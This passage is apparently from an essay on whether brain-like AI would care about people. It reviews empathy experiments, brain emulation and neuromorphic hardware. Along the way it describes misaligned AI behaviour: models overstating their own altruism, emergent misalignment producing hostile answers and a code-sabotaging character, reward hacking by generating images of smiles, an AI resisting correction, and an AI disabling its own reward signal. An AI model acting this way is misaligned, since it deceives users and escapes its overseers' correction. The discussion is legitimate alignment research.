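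On the track, when an agent had a trained decoder and coupled drives, both agents lasted about 2,100 to 2,800 steps on average. Without the coupling, they lasted about 350 steps, even though the agent could read the Partner's expression equally well. With coupled drives and an untrained, random decoder, they still lasted about 1,100 to 1,600 steps on average, which surprised the researchers. A reward that only roughly tracks another's welfare may therefore be enough to produce some helping.

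Yoshida and Man come close to building the arrangement that Byrnes describes. Their agent has a decoder that learns to read the Partner's state by training only on the agent's own states, so it can't learn from watching the Partner that the Partner's need is unimportant. A separate rule, the coupling, sets how much that reading counts toward the agent's reward. The coupling gives a real reward each time, so the learner has no error to correct. The designers supplied the coupling, its positive sign and its weight, and a negative weight would presumably have produced spite.

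The experiments favour Byrnes's view over the view that understanding alone produces help. They test Millidge's view less directly. When the Possessor could observe the Partner's energy, it received that level as a separate number alongside its own. There was no particular reason for it to represent the two levels similarly, and spillover depends on that similarity. A fairer test would present both agents' states in a common format and reward the Possessor only for its own state, as in the experiment proposed earlier.

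These agents also couldn't change the Partner's expression without feeding the Partner, or move to where they couldn't see the Partner. An agent whose reward depends on that expression could benefit from doing either, so adding those options would test whether the coupling produces reliable care or only avoidance of signs of need. The setup was also simpler because the agents expressed their states by the same rule. People and AIs express their states differently, so an AI that read people by reference to itself might often be wrong.

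Yi Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences has built agents that are more brain-like in their components. In *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task*, Feng, Zeng and Lu (2022) modelled empathy using a spiking network and an artificial form of pain. In their model, an agent first experiences its own emotion, which forms the mirror connections that later let it respond to another's. They then used the model in a task where one agent rescues another.

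The learned part closely resembles Heyes's Learned Matching, because the agent's own experience creates the link. But the designers defined what counts as pain, and an agent without pain would have nothing to link. A later paper from the group, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), adds mentalizing and has the agent imagine the effects of its actions. An informative control would keep the spiking network and its mirror connections but remove any reward for relieving the other agent's pain. If the agent still made sacrifices to rescue its companion after long training, that would be good evidence for Millidge's view.

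### Dispositions learned from human text

Language models make a useful comparison because they can behave helpfully without a brain-like design or an empathy mechanism. They first learn to predict human-written text, and developers then train them further to be helpful.

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) measured how strongly 24 models associated altruism with good things, how altruistic they said they were, and how often they acted altruistically when given the choice. On average, the models rated their own altruism at 77.5% but made the altruistic choice 65.6% of the time, where 50% would be chance. Eighteen of the 24 overrated themselves by more than five percentage points. Grok 4 Fast had the largest gap, rating its altruism at 89% but making the altruistic choice 56% of the time.

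Most models had some tendency to choose the altruistic option, but their self-descriptions overstated it. The choices are prosocial behaviour, but a model could make them because it has learned what a kind person would do in a story. Gupta and seven co-authors argue in *Position* (2026) that research attributing human-like traits such as deception to AI needs stronger evidence and shared standards. Research attributing kindness to AI needs them too.

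Models can also pick up dispositions from each other. Scientific American describes research in which a "student" model trained on a "teacher" model's answers to basic tasks acquired the teacher's unrelated traits, such as a favourite animal. Developers may therefore pass on unwanted traits even if they filter out undesirable answers.

A small amount of further training can disturb what a model has learned. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when users in the training examples asked for the flawed code for a security class. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of character that would secretly sabotage a user's code,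 as well as how to write flawed code.

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) examined how such models describe themselves. The researchers fine-tuned models on bad code or wrong answers to trivia questions, then trained them again to realign them. The models' self-descriptions were scored, with a higher score meaning that a model described itself as less aligned.

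| Training | Original model | After harmful fine-tuning | After realignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Trivia | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.15 |

Realignment reversed about 83% of the change in the models' self-descriptions for trivia, but only about 47% for code. The altruism study found that self-descriptions are an imperfect guide to behaviour, but here they changed in the expected direction each time.

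The helpfulness of language models gives some support to the view that caring behaviour can be learned from culture. But Heyes's hypothesis is more specifically about learning to share feelings, and a model can learn to write a comforting reply without learning that. Byrnes's explanation, that the models imitate people who have social drives, fits the helpfulness just as well.

One might expect emergent misalignment if the model's kindness has no dedicated reward to maintain it, like the concern that faded in the earlier toy model. After training, a language model has no circuit that keeps supplying such a reward, so new examples can change its behaviour without a reward counteracting them. But fine-tuning might also overwhelm a built-in drive, especially if engineers changed the reward at the same time.

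Researchers could test Byrnes's view that lasting concern needs a dedicated reward by training two groups of agents until both helped equally often. The first group would learn by imitating helpful examples, and the second would have a permanent reward for a partner's welfare. Both groups would then get the same narrow training in a harmful habit, while the second kept its reward. If only the second group stayed helpful in other situations, this would support Byrnes's view. To test the cultural view, researchers could train otherwise identical language models on texts that differ in how often people treat each other kindly, then give them all the same later training. Any remaining difference in how the models treated others would come from the texts.

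## How much of the brain a design would have to copy

The artificial agents that helped others mostly did so because their designers had rewarded helping or given them examples of it. A brain-like AI might instead get the motive to help from the brain it was modeled on. How likely that is depends on whether engineers copy the brain's hardware, its way of learning, or one person's entire brain.

### Copying the hardware

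Intel built Hala Point, a neuromorphic computer about the size of a microwave oven, from 1,152 of its Loihi 2 chips. Intel says it supports up to 1.15 billion artificial neurons and uses at most 2,600 watts. Sandia, the US national laboratory that received it in early 2024, says it has both of the brain-like features described earlier, spikes and combined memory and processing. Hala Point may no longer be the largest machine of its kind. *China Builds World's Largest Neuromorphic Supercomputer* (Pereira, 2025) describes Darwin Monkey, a newer system from Zhejiang University and Zhejiang Lab.

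Neither feature determines what the system will pursue. A spike passes a signal from one unit to another, and the signal can serve any purpose. A neuron that spikes when a customer looks worried could activate a unit that offers help or one that raises the price. Hala Point also runs conventional deep learning models, and the telecoms company Ericsson has used Loihi 2 to make its infrastructure more efficient. Moving a program onto such a chip may lower the electricity bill, but it doesn't change the program's goal.

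Even a neuromorphic chip that detects people's emotions needn't have any motive. Neuroscience News' *Neuromorphic Chip Decodes Brain's Emotion Waves* (2026) describes a spiking system that classifies emotions from EEG recordings in 18 microseconds, using 97.5% less energy than standard models. The same output could help a therapist comfort someone or an interrogator frighten them.

Hardware could still matter indirectly by making brain models easier to run. *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* (Chik, 2026) describes a Peking University chip that stores data and computes in one memory array. Its developers say it can model complex brain structures in real time. But any concern for others in such a model would come from the brain it reproduced.

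### Copying the cortex

Engineers have a reason to copy the cortex's ability to learn, since an AI that could learn as people do would be useful for almost any work. It may also be the easier part to copy. Byrnes points out that many programmers can write an image-recognition network, but nobody can fully explain how its trained connections tell one breed of dog from another. Similarly, engineers could copy the cortex's learning rules without understanding what an adult cortex has learned.

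Designers can leave out much of the brain. Some people live independently without a cerebellum, or with only half a cortex. An AI company doesn't need to understand the brainstem circuit that coordinates the muscles for vomiting. A company that wants an artificial scientist might decide that it doesn't need to understand the circuits for compassion either.

A design couldn't leave out every inborn drive, because a learner needs some reward function. Byrnes expects engineers to include curiosity. When rewards are rare, an agent without curiosity may never explore enough to find them. Curiosity is also risky, since the AI might investigate something interesting when people want it to do something else. But an AI without curiosity would do badly on tests of ability, so its makers would notice. A lack of compassion might not lower its scores, just as the prisoners with high psychopathy scores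 had average IQs.

This is why Byrnes thinks researchers will probably build powerful brain-like AI while they are still "perplexed" about how to give it prosocial motivation.

Companies have some commercial reason to make their AI kind, because customers dislike assistants that insult or cheat them. But customers pay for prosocial behaviour, whatever its motive, and a company can get much of that behaviour by rewarding polite and helpful answers. This is far cheaper than working out what the hypothalamus does. The difference between an AI trained this way and one that cares about people might become visible only when the AI could gain from harming someone without being caught.

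The argument about incentives matters less if Millidge is right that a learnt reward model produces some empathy as a side effect. Engineers who copied only the cortex and a few simple rewards would then get an AI with a little concern for others. But they might train that concern away without noticing, for example if it made the AI hesitate over profitable tasks.

### Recovering the brain's reward functions

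Mineault and colleagues want to copy the missing drives deliberately. They propose inferring human reward functions from behaviour, brain structure and neural recordings. Engineers could then build the useful ones into AI and leave out those that lead to aggression, power-seeking or sycophancy. The researchers also say that the right values for an AI may differ from a human's.

Behaviour alone is a poor guide to these reward functions. A man who gives money to a beggar on a busy street may want the beggar to eat, or he may want passers-by to admire him. Watching him on an empty street would help only a little if, as Byrnes thinks, people also get approval reward by imagining an audience. Adults have also learned to want most of the particular things they want, so a reward function inferred from a banker's behaviour might include a love of bonuses, which no gene specifies.

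Byrnes would rather look for the rules in the hypothalamus and brainstem. He notes that many papers study how reward signals change a learner, while far fewer examine exactly what the brain rewards. He doesn't have a good answer for which reward functions, combined with experience, would make people want revenge, fairness or the company of popular kids. In 2026, *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* made the design of reward functions a research priority alongside this search.

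Researchers have made progress on simpler instincts. Asterisk describes circuits they found by tickling rats, which Byrnes connects with laughter during play. It also describes work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard on hypothalamic neurons that make isolation unpleasant for mice and increase their interest in company afterwards. Copying the mouse circuit might give an AI something like loneliness, which would make it want people around without necessarily wanting them to be well.

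Keeping the good drives and dropping the bad ones may be difficult if they share parts. In Byrnes's proposed circuit, the same parts produce both compassion and spite, so an engineer who wanted only compassion would have to modify the circuit rather than leave out a separate one for spite.

It is also unclear how accurate the copy would need to be. Yoshida and Man's agents helped each other somewhat even when a random decoder read the partner's state, so a rough copy may be enough for small, frequent acts of help. Large sacrifices would require a more accurate copy, as the kidney example showed.

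### Social instincts or control

In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, Byrnes contrasts two ways to make a brain-like AI safe. Designers of a "controlled" AI decide quite specifically what it should want, then look for a way to make it want that. Designers of a "social-instinct" AI give it drives modelled on those behind human social and moral feelings, perhaps with some edits. Its particular goals then develop through experience, as a person's do. Byrnes thinks the two approaches might overlap.

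A controlled AI might not need to care about anyone. If its only goal were to design better solar cells within limits set by its supervisors, it could be safe as long as the goal and the limits held. But a mistake in either could be disastrous, because the AI would have no other reason to spare people. A social-instinct AI might have such a reason even in situations its designers hadn't foreseen. It would also form its own opinions about what is good for people, though, and might resist correction as a person would.

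The choice also affects what designers need from neuroscience. To build a social-instinct AI, they would need to know which human drives produce concern and how those drives interact with learning, while for a controlled AI they would mainly need a reliable way to connect a chosen goal to concepts the AI had learned. Making that connection is a version of the symbol grounding problem, which nobody has solved for either kind of AI.

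### Copying a whole brain

Whole-brain emulation would not require finding the right drives, since a complete copy would include them. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed progress toward emulation in five animals. The table adds two later results, a simulation of the mouse cortex and a map of the fly.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped at the level of single connections | Computer models |
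|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Whole nervous system, in about ten animals | Reproduce basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, with tracing and checking unfinished in 2025 | Mostly single circuits, such as control of eye movements |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Whole brain and nerve cord | Predict responses during feeding and grooming |
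| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex | Whole cortex, at rest |
| Human | About 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex | Test runs near human scale, with simplified neurons |

In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the largest brain map so far. The map contains over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*.

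The human sample is less than a millionth of a brain, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Cost is one obstacle to mapping a whole human brain. Mapping a neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion to map.

Whether a copied brain would inherit concern for others depends partly on which parts were copied. The mapped pieces of mouse and human brain are both cortex. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (2025) describes a simulation of mouse cortex with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion connections, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The researchers built it from databases of cell types and connections, so it isn't a copy of any particular mouse's brain. It also leaves out the hypothalamus,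 which contains the cells that drive mice to comfort each other. A scan of a whole zebrafish brain includes the hypothalamus, but zebrafish don't look after their young, so their hypothalamus may contain little circuitry like that for parental care.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that most models also largely omit neuromodulators such as dopamine and oxytocin, which change how whole groups of neurons respond. Researchers have sensors for only a small fraction of the hundreds of such signals. The report's minimum requirements for an emulation cover neurons, connections, cell types and timing, but not neuromodulators, so a model might count as a minimal emulation and still lack the chemistry of bonding or stress. Nobody knows whether a faithful emulation would need to include hormones from the rest of the body.

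The best-known emulated animal shows how much an emulation can leave out. In March 2026 Eon Systems described a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that a model of about 140,000 neurons exchanges signals with a simulated body every 15 milliseconds. Only a few of the model's outputs reach the body, and separately trained controllers turn them into leg movements. Learning, hormonal changes and internal states such as hunger are "largely missing", though hunger changes how a real fly responds to sugar.

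Mineault (2026) writes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". A wiring map records how many connections run from one neuron to another, but not the exact strengths or delays of those connections. In one simple fly model, researchers gave every neuron the same electrical properties and set one overall connection strength by trial and error.

Lifelike behaviour doesn't show that a copy is accurate, either. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) describes how a University of Washington team connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly body. An artificial network learned to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the result walked much like a fly, although worms have no legs. Similarly, an emulated person might speak kindly because of a language model added to fill a gap in the scan. To check whether the kindness had been copied,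 researchers would have to test the circuits that produce it as well as the conversation.

### Why a partial copy is a weaker case

A faithful copy of a caring person would be the design most likely to inherit human concern for others, because it would have the person's overlap between self and other, their inborn drives and everything they had learned. Millidge, Byrnes and Heyes should all expect it to care about people, at least at first.

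If engineers copied only the cortex of a devoted nurse, the copy might know a great deal about patients and remember caring for them. But in Byrnes's account, it would lack both the predictors that connect such thoughts to feelings and the source of the rewards, so it could recognize that a patient was frightened without being moved.

If the engineers added those predictors but wrote a simple new reward function, the copy might start with the nurse's values and then lose them, as the learner in the toy model lost its concern. Stopping all learning would preserve the copy's concern for others, but then the copy couldn't learn anything new.

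Copying the drives without the right parts of the cortex would also cause problems, since people with ventromedial prefrontal damage put less effort into helping others. Even with the correct wiring, an emulation with the wrong chemistry might help less, since an anti-anxiety drug made rats free fewer trapped companions. Some missing parts may not matter, since the man without an insula remained caring. Until researchers know which parts matter, they can't safely assume that copying 90% of the brain would preserve 90% of its concern for others.

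The most promising design, whole brain emulation, is also likely to arrive late. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away, though AI has already cut the cost of tracing neurons and might shorten the wait. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI long before emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* discusses the hope that emulations could provide large amounts of trusted human thinking while superintelligence is being developed, which they can do only if they arrive before superintelligence does.

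### Would people count as its own kind?

Even an accurate copy of human social drives could be directed at the wrong targets. In people, these drives probably start from inborn responses to faces, voices and touch. An AI in a datacentre may have no camera, microphone or skin. If it meets people only as text, it will have little to tell them apart from other AIs, which also write text and may send it far more messages. An AI that treated whatever talked to it as its own kind might care mostly about other AIs.

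Engineers could choose the detectors themselves. Face-detection software is common and could trigger an artificial version of the social attention reflex. But a face detector also responds to photographs and generated images. If an AI were rewarded for detecting smiling faces, it could generate millions of images of them with much less effort than making anyone happy. A stricter detector, such as one that required a heartbeat, might miss a person asking for help by email.

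Animals can manage with crude detectors because they learn the rest from experience. Young birds imprint on a parent and learn to follow it, and goslings that hatched in front of the biologist Konrad Lorenz followed him instead. Asterisk describes a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman of how infants might build richer concepts from simple cues. The model first learns to recognize hands by detecting when one thing makes another move. With a face detector as well, it can learn where people are looking, because eyes tend to turn towards hands. An AI might learn what a person is in a similar way if it had a camera and spent its early training around people.

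The AI may not have to see humans as its own kind. Geoffrey Hinton has said he is more optimistic about alignment because mothers have an instinct that lets a baby strongly influence someone much more intelligent and powerful. Asterisk suggests that this idea could become a research programme. Parental care is a good model in one respect, since a baby can neither return its mother's care nor compete with her. But parents usually favour their own children, and they overrule those children for their own good. An AI with this drive might protect people and also make everyday decisions for them.

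An emulated human would at first see people as its own kind, though that could change. If it ran a hundred times faster than a brain, a one-second smile would seem to last over a minute and a half. Its inborn detectors for human movement might no longer respond to people moving so slowly, and it would find companionship most easily with other emulations running at the same speed.

### Upbringing, editing and copies

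Byrnes argues that a loving human family wouldn't be enough to make an AI safe. He still expects a social-instinct AI's experience to matter, because its drives would determine what it learned from that experience. An AI that couldn't feel a hug might learn little from one, like the mice given a drug that dulled their sense of touch.

Developers would have an advantage over parents, because they could raise one AI well and copy it. Giving every machine a ten-year childhood would be expensive, but developers could afford to do it once. They could also raise several AIs, test copies of each in thousands of situations, and keep the kindest. But they might select the one best at appearing kind, and any hidden faults it had would be in every copy.

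Copying could also change whom the AI cares about. Human concern is usually strongest for close relatives, and an AI's copies would resemble it more than any human relative resembles another. Perfect impartiality wouldn't solve this. If 80 billion AIs shared the world with 8 billion people and each mind counted equally, people would have only about 9% of the total weight, which illustrates Patel's objection to Sutskever. Competition could make the problem worse if owners kept copying the AIs that earned the most and concern for people sometimes reduced earnings.

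People can't rewrite their own hypothalamus, but an AI might be able to edit its reward function. If it minded other people's pain mainly because the resulting reward signal was unpleasant, it would have a reason to switch that signal off. An AI that wanted those people to be better off should see that switching the signal off would make it less likely to help them, and leave it on. Engineers could keep the reward function out of the AI's reach, but they would have to maintain that barrier against a system that might become better at programming than they are.

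The table compares what each view would predict for the main designs, assuming that any copied drives respond to humans.

| Design | What it copies | If concern follows from modelling others as oneself | If concern needs inborn drives | If concern is learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program on neuromorphic hardware | Spikes, or memory and processing in one place | No | No | No |
| Cortex-like learner with simple rewards | The ability to learn | Some at first, though it may fade | No | Only with suitable rewards and upbringing |
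| Cortex-like learner with human social drives | Learning and selected reward functions | Yes, and more likely to last | Yes, if the drives are copied correctly | Likely, with a suitable upbringing |
| Copy of a caring person's cortex alone | Knowledge and some learned values | Possibly, if enough of the reward model is included | Little, and it would fade with learning | Possibly at first, depending on later experience |
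| Faithful emulation of a caring person | The whole brain, its chemistry and its signals from the body | Yes | Yes | Yes, though later experience could change it |
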